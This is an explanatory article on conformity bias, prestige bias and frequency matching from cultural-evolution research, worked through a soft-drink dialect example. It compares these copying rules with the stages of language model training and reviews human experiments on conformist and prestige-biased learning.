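# Conformity bias, prestige bias and frequency matching in language model training

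## Copying rules and the training of language models

Conformity bias, prestige bias and frequency matching are three rules a learner can follow when other people do the same thing in several ways. A learner with a conformity bias copies the most common option more often than its share of the population would predict. One with a prestige bias gives extra weight to people whom others respect. A learner that matches frequencies copies each option in proportion to how often it appears. The rules come from the study of cultural evolution, which treats languages, skills and customs as things people inherit from one another. They are relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models also learn from people, through their writing. The rule their learning resembles may differ between stages of training.

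Suppose that half the people in a town call a soft drink "soda", 30% call it "pop" and 20% call it "coke". A newcomer hears all three words and has to choose one. Each word is a *variant*, one of several competing forms of the same thing. These words do compete in American English. Burridge (2025), in *Statistical field theory for dialectology*, mapped the share of Americans born in 1950 who say "soda" and found fairly sharp boundaries around the Northeast, St. Louis and Milwaukee.

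### What the newcomer does

Under the simplest rule, the newcomer picks one resident at random and uses that person's word. The newcomer then adopts "soda" with probability 0.5, "pop" with probability 0.3 and "coke" with probability 0.2. Researchers call this *unbiased transmission*, which is the same as frequency matching. An unbiased learner still copies the majority word more often than any other, so Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla, in *Chapter 4 Biased transmission*, advise against describing conformity as "copying the majority". In the technical sense, a conformist learner copies the majority word with a probability higher than the share of residents who use it.

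An *adoption curve* plots the probability that a newcomer adopts a variant against that variant's share of the population. For unbiased transmission, the curve is a straight diagonal, so a share of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.2. Other copying rules bend the line, and conformity bends it into an S.

*Content bias* is favouring a variant for its own properties, whatever its frequency and whoever uses it. If "pop" is short and easy to remember, for example, each person who says it might influence a newcomer twice as much as someone who uses another word. The newcomer's weights are then 0.5 for "soda", 0.6 for "pop" and 0.2 for "coke". Dividing by their total, 1.3, gives probabilities of about 38%, 46% and 15%. The newcomer is now more likely to choose "pop" than "soda", even though fewer people use it. The odds of choosing "soda" over "coke" are still five to two.

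Burridge's model of dialect change represents content bias and conformity as separate terms of one equation. Swapping the labels of the two competing words distinguishes these terms. The swap changes the sign of the bias term, which favours one particular word however common it is, but leaves the conformity term unchanged, because conformists favour whichever word is more common. Burridge lists ease of learning, the social prestige of a variant and deliberate standardisation by authorities as possible causes of a measured bias, and leaves the interpretation to sociolinguists.

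### How a town loses words when nobody is biased

A rule for one learner does not settle what becomes of the town. Let N newcomers replace the N residents in every generation, each copying a random member of the generation before. If p is the share of a word now and p′ its share in the next generation, then, as Mesoudi (2021), in *Model 1*, derives,

p′ = p.

The equation predicts no change in the share of "coke" speakers, but it holds exactly only for an infinite population. In a town of 100 where 20% say "coke", the number of "coke" speakers in the next generation varies like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The share may well come out at 17% or 24%. The generation after that copies from the new share, and nothing pulls it back to 20%. This random change, together with the eventual loss of variants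 it causes, is called *drift*.

Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla (2022), in *Chapter 1 Unbiased transmission*, simulated unbiased copying with two variants that began at roughly equal shares. Over 200 generations, the shares varied widely among 100 people, and a variant could disappear, but they barely changed among 10,000. The same effect can be calculated for the soft-drink town from the probability that two residents, drawn at random with replacement, use different words. This probability starts at 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, and unbiased copying multiplies it, on average, by (1 − 1/N) in each generation, where N is the number of residents. After 200 generations, it averages about 0.08 in a town of 100 and 0.61 in a town of 10,000.

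Rare words are the most likely to disappear by chance. If one resident in a hundred says "tonic", the chance that no newcomer copies that resident is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance that "coke", which has 20 speakers, disappears in one step is below one in a billion.

Given enough time, and provided nobody invents or imports a new word, drift leaves only one. The chance that a particular word survives equals its starting share. Because p′ = p on average in every generation, the expected share of "coke" stays at 20%. Eventually its actual share will be either 1, with some probability u, or 0, with probability 1 − u. Its expected share is then u, so u must be 0.2. By the same argument, "soda" takes over with probability 0.5 and "pop" with probability 0.3. The result also follows from tracing who copied whom. Far enough in the future, everyone's word will descend from one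 original resident's, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the chance that the ancestor said "coke" is 20%.

A town where everybody says "soda" is weak evidence of conformity, since drift alone would produce such a town half the time. Averages can also mislead. Acerbi and colleagues simulated towns of 1,000 people that started evenly split between two variants. Each variant's mean share across runs stayed near one half for both unbiased learners and perfect conformists, even though every conformist town ended up using only one variant.

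According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Bentley and colleagues compared the statistics of first names, dog breeds and song charts with simulated drift and concluded that drift was an important process, without ruling out selection. Later critics found patterns in other statistics that drift does not produce. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that the overall distribution of baby names resembles the output of pure drift, even though the forces driving each name's rise and fall are almost entirely deterministic. Similarly, the fact that a language model keeps giving one answer does not by itself identify the rule that produced this behavior.

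### How developers make a language model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers build the model in stages, and the soft-drink words can appear at each stage.

Developers begin with a corpus, a huge collection of text from the web, books and other sources. Suppose the phrase "a can of" is followed by "soda", "pop" and "coke" in the same proportions as in the town. Developers then filter the corpus by removing duplicates and spam, and often pages that an automatic classifier scores as poor. If the remaining pages come mostly from people who say "soda", the word's share rises before training starts. This is the stage to compare with prestige bias, because a filter gives some writers more weight than others.

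The next stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually follow. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so pretraining is the stage that most resembles frequency matching. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes large models as systems designed to reproduce the actual probabilities of sequences of text, on average. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

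To give the model that habit, developers tune it on demonstrations, a much smaller set of example answers. The loss function is usually the same as before, so the model now moves towards the wording of whoever wrote the examples. If those writers all say "soda", the model becomes less likely to use the other two words, largely regardless of how common they are in the town.

The next stage is *preference tuning*, in which raters compare outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people supply such ratings. A rater who finds familiar wording slightly better may favour "soda" without meaning to, and any such tendency among raters enters the training at this stage. This is also one stage where researchers look for the cause of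 *mode collapse*, in which a tuned model concentrates on a few outputs although its base model gave many. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on the answer being right.

The last step, sampling, happens every time someone uses the model. A program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature can sharpen those probabilities first, so that "soda" comes up more than half the time. This setting is the closest counterpart to a conformity exponent, a power applied to each share.

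In the simple models above, a newcomer to the town adopts one word and never uses the other two. A base model stores the probabilities of all three, and the program draws from them afresh each time, so it can keep producing "coke" in a fifth of cases indefinitely. Drift over generations requires a series of learners, each learning from the one before, and a model trained once on human text is only one of them.

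A chain forms when models learn from the output of other models. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) started from 50,000 passages and ran a chain of ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the same base model on text written by the previous generation's model. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, as expected from drift. Drift was not the only cause, because the default sampling settings, a temperature of 0.8 and a cutoff that excluded the least likely tokens, also favour common forms. Guo and colleagues also argue that each round amplifies the models' built-in leanings, for instance towards regular grammar, an effect closer to content bias.

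### Whether pretraining is a kind of cultural learning

People often predict how AI systems will behave by analogy with a more familiar process, such as genetic evolution, but they disagree about which process to use. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, rejects the evolution analogy because nobody trains language models the way evolution works. Each animal starts learning from scratch, takes billions of learning steps and dies before evolution takes a single step. Pope also estimates that human culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns is passed on.

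Language model training can also be compared with how a single person learns. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared a model's early wrong guesses at the next token with a child's attempts to say a word. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as Arctic seal hunting, which the young have to learn by imitating their elders because no one can reason out the whole procedure alone. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accepted that account of seal hunting but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He rejected the comparison between models and children because a language model learns from examples of what people did, while animals learn from the consequences of their own actions.

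Another objection, which bears more directly on the three copying rules, is that human cultural learning is selective in a way that pretraining is not. Mesoudi (2024) writes in *Cultural Evolution*, an encyclopedia entry, that people "typically do not copy randomly", and names prestige, conformity and content among their biases. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses this selectivity to argue against the likeness between human learning and pretraining. People become more likely to try skateboarding after seeing someone they admire take it up, and less likely after seeing someone they despise do so. They imitate because, at some level, they want to. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce the tokens it observes, without any wanting involved and regardless of who wrote them.

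This seems right as a description of pretraining, and it places pretraining near unbiased transmission, the rule that people seldom follow. It is less clear whether training as a whole is unselective. Byrnes also describes the later stages as "privileging some pretrained behavioral patterns over other pretrained behavioral patterns", which is selection among variants, and filtering also selects at an earlier stage. But developers and raters do much of the selecting in both cases, whereas Mesoudi's biases belong to the learner. How closely training resembles human cultural learning therefore depends partly on whether developers and raters favour common variants, respected sources or something else.

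## How conformist copying favours the majority

A conformist learner adopts the most common variant with a probability higher than that variant's share. Researchers mostly use two formulas to express how much higher. The older one covers two variants and three role models. The later one works for any number of variants, which makes it easier to apply to a language model.

### Two variants and three role models

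Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the standard model in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. In it, a newcomer meets three randomly chosen residents, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. *Model 5*, from the same tutorial as Mesoudi's *Model 1*, lists what happens next. Here p is the share of residents who use variant A, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1.

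| Residents met who use A | Chance of meeting them | Probability of adopting A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1−p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1−p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1−p)³ | 0 |

When D = 0, a newcomer who meets two users of A and one user of B adopts A two times in three, as if copying one of the three at random. When D = 1, the newcomer always adopts A, the majority choice.

To find A's share in the next generation, multiply the last two columns and add up the rows:

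p′ = p³ + p²(1−p)(2 + D) + p(1−p)²(1 − D).

The terms without D come to p[p² + 2p(1−p) + (1−p)²]. The bracket equals 1, because it is the square of p + (1−p), so these terms reduce to p, the unbiased result. The terms with D come to D·p²(1−p) − D·p(1−p)², which simplifies to D·p(1−p)(2p−1). Therefore

p′ = p + D·p(1−p)(2p−1).

The last factor is positive when A is in the majority and negative when it is in the minority. With p = 0.7 and D = 1, the next share is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.784.

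Plotting p′ against p gives the S-shaped adoption curve. It lies below the diagonal for shares under one half and above it for larger shares, and it meets the diagonal at 0, 0.5 and 1. Even at D = 1, the majority's boost is at most about 9.6 percentage points, when its share is near 79%.

Small boosts add up, however. At D = 1, a share that starts at 70% rises to 78%, 88%, 96% and 99.5% over four generations. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, because each generation multiplies any small departure from it by 1 + D/2. The only stable outcomes are that everyone uses A or nobody does.

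Under drift, a variant that starts at 55% has a 55% chance of taking over. In the simulations of *Model 5*, with 1,000 people and full conformity, a variant that started at 55% took over in most or all runs within 50 generations.

### Many variants and the conformity exponent

The soft-drink town has three words, so it needs a more general formula. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, give the probability of adopting variant j as

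P_j = b_j^a / Σ_k b_k^a,

where b_j is the variant's share and the sum runs over all the variants. The learner raises every share to the power a, the *conformity exponent*, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Setting a = 1 gives frequency matching, and any larger value gives conformity. As a grows without limit, the learner always picks the most common variant.

Suppose "soda", "pop" and "coke" have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. With a = 2, the squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38. Dividing each square by that sum gives a newcomer about a 66% chance of saying "soda", 24% for "pop" and 11% for "coke". With a = 10, the chances are about 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. A newcomer could still say "coke", but a town of 100 newcomers would probably lose the word in one generation.

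The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of "soda" against "coke" are 5 to 2, and an exponent of 2 turns them into 25 to 4. Conformity raises the odds to the power a, so it multiplies the log-odds by a. On a graph of log-odds after copying against log-odds before, this changes the *slope* of the line. A content bias multiplies the odds in favour of one variant by the same number however common that variant is, so it moves the line up or down by a fixed amount, a *shift*. Sampling temperature changes a language model's probabilities in the same way as conformity, by raising them to a power.

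For two variants near an even split, full conformity with three role models (D = 1) has about the same effect as an exponent of a = 1.5, and the match is still close at p = 0.7. An exponent of 10 therefore describes a far more conformist learner than the original model allowed.

With more than two variants, a word can also gain speakers without having a majority. If one word has 40% of speakers and three others have 20% each, an exponent of 2 raises the first word's share to 57%.

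### Why copying the majority can pay

The basic argument for conformity is the same as that of the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Suppose each resident independently picks the better of two techniques with probability 0.7. A newcomer who knows nothing about the techniques gets the better one 70% of the time by copying a random resident, 78.4% of the time by following the majority among three residents, and about 92% of the time by following the majority among eleven.

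Conformity can also filter out copying errors. In a town where everyone ties a good knot, suppose one newcomer in ten misremembers the lesson and ties a bad one. If newcomers copy residents at random, the share of good knots shrinks by a tenth each generation, to about 35% after ten generations. If they follow the majority of three residents and then make errors at the same rate, the share settles at about 83%. Nakahashi and colleagues argue that this benefit would exist even in an unchanging environment, although they did not include such errors in their models.

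The anthropologist John Tooby objected that a newly useful behaviour is rare just after the environment changes, so a population of strong conformists would keep copying the old one. Henrich and Boyd tested this objection with 152 simulations in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998). Each simulated population had several groups, with some migration between them. Each group lived in one of two environments, which favoured different behaviours and could switch at random. Genes determined how much individuals relied on learning from others and how strongly they conformed when they did. Almost everyone began as a purely individual learner, and selection then ran for 300,000 generations.

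Conformity evolved to nearly full strength when the environment had at least an 80% chance of staying the same from one generation to the next. Its strength, D, stayed above 0.8 until that chance fell to around 60%, then collapsed. Social learning declined much earlier, from 67% of all learning when the environment was 98% stable to 20% when it was 70% stable. This probably explains why Tooby's objection had less force than expected. In unstable conditions most individuals learned for themselves, so a newly useful behaviour could become common before anyone had to copy it.

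Henrich and Boyd let the environment vary across both places and time. Nakahashi and colleagues modelled the two separately and found that only variation between places strongly favours conformity. In their spatial model, each site had its own best trait, and people moved between sites. If conformity carried no fitness penalty, the strongest conformists replaced everyone else unless the penalty for individual learning was small and migration was frequent. When the environment varied only over time, conformists survived only if the penalty for individual learning was neither very small nor very large, and usually alongside other kinds of learner.

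The difference arises because migrants bring in unsuitable traits but are a minority, so copying the local majority screens those traits out. A change in the environment, by contrast, makes the existing majority wrong wherever the change occurs. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, conformity no longer stayed near full strength when they removed migration, which is consistent with this explanation.

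Whether conformity helps a useful trait spread also depends on how many traits there are. Suppose a learner samples three people and copies the most common trait among them, choosing at random if all three differ. With two traits, the better one gains only if its share exceeds one half. Nakahashi and colleagues show that with n traits, if the worse ones are equally common, the better one gains once its share exceeds 1/n. A useful trait at 40% falls to 35% when it has one rival but rises to 45% when it has three equally common rivals, because the people with worse traits are split among them. Most of the effect comes from the increase from two traits to four. Earlier models with only two traits may therefore have understated the case for conformity.

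Researchers have also used conformity to explain why neighbouring groups stay different. Henrich and Boyd point out that unbiased copying between two cultures steadily erodes their differences, while conformity can restore each group's local majority. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* instead predicts that norm reinforcement sustains cultural variation.

### When the majority is wrong

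The jury argument works in reverse when people do worse than chance. If each resident picks the better technique with probability 0.3, the majority in a group of three is right 21.6% of the time, and the majority in a group of eleven about 8%. The argument also weakens when people's choices are not independent. Eleven residents who all learned from the same neighbour provide little more evidence than the neighbour alone.

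Conformist copying also works against good inventions, because they start out rare. If 5% of a town has adopted a better technique, full conformity with three role models cuts its share to about 0.7% in one generation. With an exponent of 2, its odds fall from 1:19 to 1:361. A content bias would then have to multiply the odds by more than 19 for the technique to spread.

Strong conformists therefore need other people who find things out for themselves. *Strong conformity requires a greater proportion of asocial learning* reaches this conclusion and adds that strong conformity achieves lower fitness than an equivalent payoff-based strategy. Nakahashi and colleagues suggest that people could combine the two strategies by picking out the most successful individuals and then copying what is most common among them.

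### What experiments on people have found

Social psychologists use "conformity" in another sense, which goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. People conform in this sense when they give up their own judgement or preference because others disagree. Van Leeuwen and Haun (2014) warn against confusing this with the definition used in cultural evolution. Someone who gives in to a unanimous group half the time has conformed in Asch's sense but has copied the group less often than its 100% share would predict. A newcomer with no opinion about soft drinks can be a strong conformist in the evolutionary sense without giving up a preference.

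To test for conformist transmission, researchers have to vary the share of people doing something and measure how the response changes. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, did this at Edinburgh Zoo. Visitors could write or draw answers on cards to questions about the zoo's primate research centre. Sixteen earlier answers hung above the desk, and 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them were written rather than drawn. The researchers ran seven sessions at each percentage and collected 1,105 cards, of which they analysed 738 after discarding those of very poor quality.

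Visitors wrote more when they saw more writing. Text made up 38% of answers on average when the display was all drawings, and 69% when it was half text. The relationship was close to a straight line, and although a curved model fitted slightly better, it bent in the opposite direction from the S-shaped curve of conformist copying. Claidière and colleagues concluded that people copied roughly in proportion to what they saw, and found no sign of "hyper-conformity", their name for conformist transmission.

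The line was straight but shallower than the diagonal expected from unbiased copying. Each extra 10 percentage points of text in the display raised the share of text in the answers by only about 5 points. The data look as though half the visitors copied a random card, while the rest wrote text about 85% of the time whatever they saw. Claidière and colleagues predicted that if each session's answers became the next session's display, text would climb to roughly 80%, even starting from only drawings. A mild shared preference and proportional copying can therefore produce a large majority without any conformist bias.

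Laboratory experiments have produced more evidence of disproportionate copying. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) gave adults puzzles that involved mentally rotating shapes, showed them other people's answers and let them change their own. The responses fitted conformist transmission, particularly when participants saw more than ten other people's answers. An earlier experiment by Efferson and colleagues (2008) also found conformity on average, but participants varied widely and some did not conform.

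Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested the prediction about the number of variants. They analysed data from 74 participants, mostly students, who sat in groups of 5 to 11 and tried to pick the longest of two to six lines shown for three seconds. Participants answered, saw everyone else's real answers one at a time, and answered again. Their pay depended on the second answer. After seeing the other answers, participants changed a little over 10% of their decisions when there were two lines and almost 30% when there were six.

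The researchers fitted an S-curve to the second answers. According to the curve, when there were six lines and 80% of the others had chosen one of them, a participant had a 99.95% chance of choosing it too, which is strongly disproportionate copying. With two lines, the chance was only 59% for the same majority.

Taken literally, 59% is less than proportional, but it can't be compared cleanly with the diagonal because participants had already formed a view of the lines and the fit left out cases in which someone chose the same option both times. Muthukrishna and colleagues instead classified people by the steepness of their individual curves, and 97% counted as conformist to some degree. To do this, they fixed each curve's midpoint at the level expected by chance, although the midpoints they had measured for the whole group were higher. The finding that conformity strengthens with more options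 looks more secure than the 97% figure.

A second experiment, with 30 pairs of lines, went against the theory that conformity exists to filter out copying errors. The researchers replaced up to 40% of the displayed answers with random ones and told participants how likely this was. If the theory were right, people should conform more strongly when the information is noisier. Instead, the chance of following an 80% majority fell from 95% when 70% of the information was genuine to 85% when 60% was.

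These studies suggest that people can copy the majority disproportionately but do not always do so. The setting may matter, because laboratory participants usually see a tally of other people's choices on a screen, without effort, and have little other information. Zoo visitors had cards to look at, preferences of their own and no particular reason to count other people's choices.

### S-shaped curves without conformists

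Researchers often infer conformity from an S-shaped adoption curve. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) asked whether other copying rules could produce the same shape. They simulated groups of 100 individuals who each started with one of two variants at random, and ran each of ten rules 1,000 times. For each rule, they plotted the probability of copying a variant against its share of the group and checked whether an S-curve or a straight line fitted better.

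Two rules with no conformist bias gave S-curves. Under the first rule, everybody copied at random from the same five individuals. Five people are more likely than a hundred to agree by chance, and when they do, everyone copies their variant, even if some of the population still has the other one. Respected elders or experts could have this effect. Under the second rule, individuals always copied one variant when they met it but copied the other only some of the time, which is a content bias.

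Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reran the simulations and argued that the second result was an artefact. Every run started near an even split, so the preferred variant's share was almost always above one half and the other's below. Pooling runs that favoured A with runs that favoured B joined two straight lines of different slopes into what looked like an S. When they started runs from the full range of shares, the S disappeared.

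Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'*, accepted this explanation of the curve but answered that real experiments also pool groups and often begin after many animals have picked up a behaviour. They added that the critics had reproduced the result for small sets of demonstrators. They also suggested that a well-known study of wild great tits could have found its S-curve without any conformist birds. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Author Correction* that this last inference was wrong.

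The original warning still applies, but more narrowly. An S-curve is good evidence of conformity if researchers have checked for shared preferences and for a few individuals whom everyone copies, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

### Counting people or counting instances

The formulas so far take a variant's share as given, but a learner has to estimate it. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* (Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, 2019) distinguishes learners who count the people who do something from learners who count the times they see it done. Suppose two people in a group of five perform behaviour A 25 times each, and the other three perform behaviour B 10 times each. B has the majority of people, three to two, but A has the majority of instances, 50 to 30.

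If a share p of people perform A, and each does so r times as often as each user of B performs B, then A's share of instances is

p_i = pr / (pr + 1 − p).

With p = 0.26 and r = 3, A makes up 51% of instances. Conformists will drive A to fixation if they count instances, but out of the population if they count people.

A's share can move in opposite directions in the two groups even when both see A as the minority behaviour. With p = 0.31, r = 1.5 and a conformity exponent of 1.5, learners who count people see A at 31% and adopt it with probability 0.23, so its share falls. Learners who count instances see A at 40% and adopt it with probability 0.36, so its share rises from 31% to 36% and keeps rising until everybody performs A. Counting instances multiplies A's odds by r before the exponent applies. On a log-odds scale, this multiplication shifts the adoption curve and the exponent changes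 its slope.

Morgan and colleagues cite a study of 2.7 million Twitter users, which found that extreme political views seemed common because a small, very active group posted many links to extreme sources. A corpus built from such posts would also include each post separately, so the most active users would be counted many times.

It is not clear whether people count how many individuals make a choice or how many times they see it made. Many laboratory experiments show each person's choice only once, so the two counts are the same. Morgan and colleagues cite evidence that people take some account of whether observations are independent. The jury argument gives them a reason to, since 25 performances by one person are not 25 separate judgements.

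## How prestige-biased copying works

A learner with a prestige bias gives people more weight the more others respect, watch or copy them. Counting instances also weights people unequally, but the extra weight goes to whoever is most active.

### Attention as a guide to skill

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the standard explanation in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Learners do best by copying skilled people, but skill is often hard to judge. In *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019), a review of the theory and its tests, Jiménez and Mesoudi give the example of hunting large, widely scattered game. A hunter's catch depends on more than skill, so a novice would have to follow many hunts to find out who is best.

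Suppose some novices can nevertheless rank the hunters roughly. They offer the best ones praise, help and favours in return for time with them, so the best hunters attract the most followers. A novice who arrives later can skip the ranking and copy whoever receives the most attention. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection favoured people who took this shortcut. The shortcut works only if some earlier learners judged skill for themselves, because attention that only copies other people's attention carries no information about hunting skill.

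Prestige bias differs from *success bias*, which is copying people who visibly do well, such as the hunter who brings home the most meat. According to the theory, learners should rely on prestige only when they can't easily see results. Prestige also differs from dominance, which makes people defer out of fear. People defer to a prestigious person voluntarily, because they admire that person or hope to learn something.

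Learners can judge a person's prestige from two kinds of cue. Jiménez and Mesoudi call features of the person, such as age, confidence, clothes or a job title, *first-order cues*. *Second-order cues* are other people's behaviour towards that person, including whom they watch, copy and help. Anyone can fake confidence, and how much respect a suit earns depends on the group. Other people's attention is harder to fake, and it changes as they learn more about the person.

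### Weighing people instead of counting them

A simple formula for prestige bias gives each resident a weight. If W_j is the total weight of everyone who uses variant j, a newcomer adopts that variant with probability

q_j = W_j / Σ_k W_k,

where the sum runs over all the variants. If everyone has the same weight, the formula reduces to frequency matching.

Suppose that 10 of the soft-drink town's 100 residents are prestigious, that 8 of those 10 say "coke", and that newcomers count each prestigious resident ten times.

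| Word | Ordinary speakers | Prestigious speakers | Total weight | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soda | 49 | 1 | 59 | 31% |
| pop | 29 | 1 | 39 | 21% |
| coke | 12 | 8 | 92 | 48% |

"Coke" starts with the smallest share, 20% of speakers, but prestige bias can make it the most common word among newcomers. It overtakes "soda" once each prestigious resident counts more than about 5.3 times as much as any other resident. If newcomers copied only prestigious residents, 80% of them would say "coke". A conformity exponent cannot produce this reversal, because raising shares to a positive power widens or narrows the gaps between them without changing their order.

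Prestige bias favors whichever word prestigious speakers use, so "coke" gains only while they use it more than everyone else does. Suppose ten of the newcomers later become prestigious for reasons unrelated to how they talk. On average, about 48% of them will say "coke", the same as everyone else, so the next generation will copy the three words roughly in proportion to their shares. "Coke" will keep its gains but stop growing. A content bias would continue to help the word in every generation.

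### What experiments have found

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) tested whether young children use other people's attention when deciding whom to copy. They showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched one of the women for 10 seconds and ignored the other. In further clips, the women appeared separately and chose differently from each other, for example between two drinks or between balls and blocks to use with a new toy. The children then chose for themselves.

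The odds that a child copied a woman were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her, which is equivalent to children copying the watched woman about 61% of the time. In the weighted formula, her weight was about one and a half times the other woman's. The researchers varied which woman received the attention, so a general liking for one of them or for her choices can't explain the difference.

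The effect did not extend to words. When the women used the same made-up name, "stroop", for different objects, the children sided slightly more often with the woman the bystanders had ignored. With 23 answers, this could easily be chance, and the children may have been tired because the naming test always came last. Still, this test is the closest to the soft-drink example, and it provides no evidence that children pick up words this way.

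In a second study, 48 children saw bystanders watch a woman either handle objects or choose food. The children later copied her about 69% of the time when the test was in the same domain, and 52% of the time, close to chance, when it was in the other. The 69% rate is equivalent to giving her a little over twice the weight of the other woman, far below the factor of ten in the soft-drink town. A reputation built over years may count for more than a few seconds of bystanders' attention, but the experiment can't show how much more.

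Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, let prestige develop among the participants. They recruited 269 people online, in 30 groups of up to ten, for a quiz of 100 two-choice questions. On any question, players could answer for themselves or click "Ask Someone Else" and use another player's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions.

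In ten of the groups, players who asked for help in the first round could see everyone's score, so they generally copied high scorers. In the second round the scores were hidden, and players given a choice between seeing how often others had been copied and seeing random ID numbers strongly preferred the copying counts. In another ten groups, players could choose between scores and copying counts in the second round, and they strongly preferred scores. Both results match the theory's prediction that people use prestige as a substitute for information about success.

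The remaining ten groups had seen only ID numbers in the first round, so their copying counts were unrelated to skill. These players showed no clear preference for the counts. The estimate leaned toward a preference but had a wide margin of error, so the experiment does not establish that people ignore uninformative prestige.

When players in the first two sets of groups looked at the counts, they chose the most-copied person available about 98% of the time. The weighted formula could match this rate only if the leader's weight far exceeded everyone else's. But players seldom asked for help. In the second round, they asked on 13.5% of questions where prestige was the useful cue, compared with 9% in the groups with meaningless counts. Average scores did not differ reliably between conditions.

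Prestige also didn't lead players to the best performers when nobody could see scores. The three highest scorers in the whole experiment happened to be in the groups that saw only ID numbers, and other players copied them just two, three and five times. A favourite, copied more than ten times, emerged in 16 of the 20 groups that had seen scores but in only two of the other ten.

The theory is less clear about whether prestige in one field carries over to another. Henrich and Gil-White wrote that prestige can be specific to a domain, but also that prestigious people have influence outside their own domain. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) tested this in *Trusting the experts* with a similar quiz taken by 397 people. Players preferred to know how often others had copied someone on the current topic, even though that count covered only 15 questions and the count for all topics covered 60. Their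 second choice was the count for all topics, and their third was the count for a different topic, which they still preferred to a random number.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe one by Atkisson and colleagues (2012), in which participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other people had supposedly looked at each design. As predicted, participants copied designs with longer viewing times, but they still did so when they could also see each design's score. In a study by Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), participants didn't like quotations any more when the researchers attributed them to someone famous. They could judge a quotation for themselves and gained nothing by choosing well, so they had little reason to use prestige.

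### Whether prestige tracks skill

Copying prestigious people is useful only if they tend to know more than others. Field studies provide some support for this, but several measured either prestige or skill poorly.

Reyes-García and colleagues (2008) asked Tsimane villagers in the Bolivian Amazon to list important men. They found no link between a man's prestige and his knowledge of medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that 72% of the nominations went to men who held formal positions, so the question partly measured power. Reyes-García and colleagues based their measure of prestige on the few nominations that mentioned personal qualities. They also treated the most common answer about each plant as correct, although the majority could be wrong.

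Von Rueden and colleagues (2008) asked about respect instead, also among the Tsimane, and found that better hunters were much more respected. But education and fluency in Spanish, not hunting skill, predicted influence over disputes at community meetings. Hunting had become less important in the village. People may keep admiring a skill after it has become much less useful, in which case newcomers who copied the most respected men would learn something outdated.

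In Fiji, Henrich and Henrich (2010) found that villagers tended to name the same women as wise and as knowledgeable about medicinal plants. This shows that prestigious people tend to have a reputation for knowledge, which is almost true by definition. To show that prestige bias is useful, researchers have to measure what those people actually know.

Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2018) studied whether prestige reflects skill among Hadza hunters in Tanzania. They asked people to rank hunters from photographs, then tested the hunters. Higher-ranked men were better archers, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, but they did not have sharper eyesight. This is the best evidence in the review that prestige reflects skill, at least for hunting in a society that still depends on it.

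A survey by Garfield and colleagues (2018) of more than 1,000 ethnographic texts from 60 cultures also linked prestige to knowledge and skill, but found little sign that people preferentially copied prestigious individuals. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that earlier anthropologists may not have been interested in who learned from whom. They describe the overall evidence for prestige-biased learning as mixed.

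### Whether ordinary reasoning explains the evidence

Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias* (*Synthese*), argues that people pursuing their goals would often behave as if they had a prestige bias. Suppose a pregnant woman asks her mother, her doctor and a health service website what to avoid eating, and then gives up brie. She wants a healthy baby and consults sources that are likely to be reliable, which explains her behaviour without a special copying bias.

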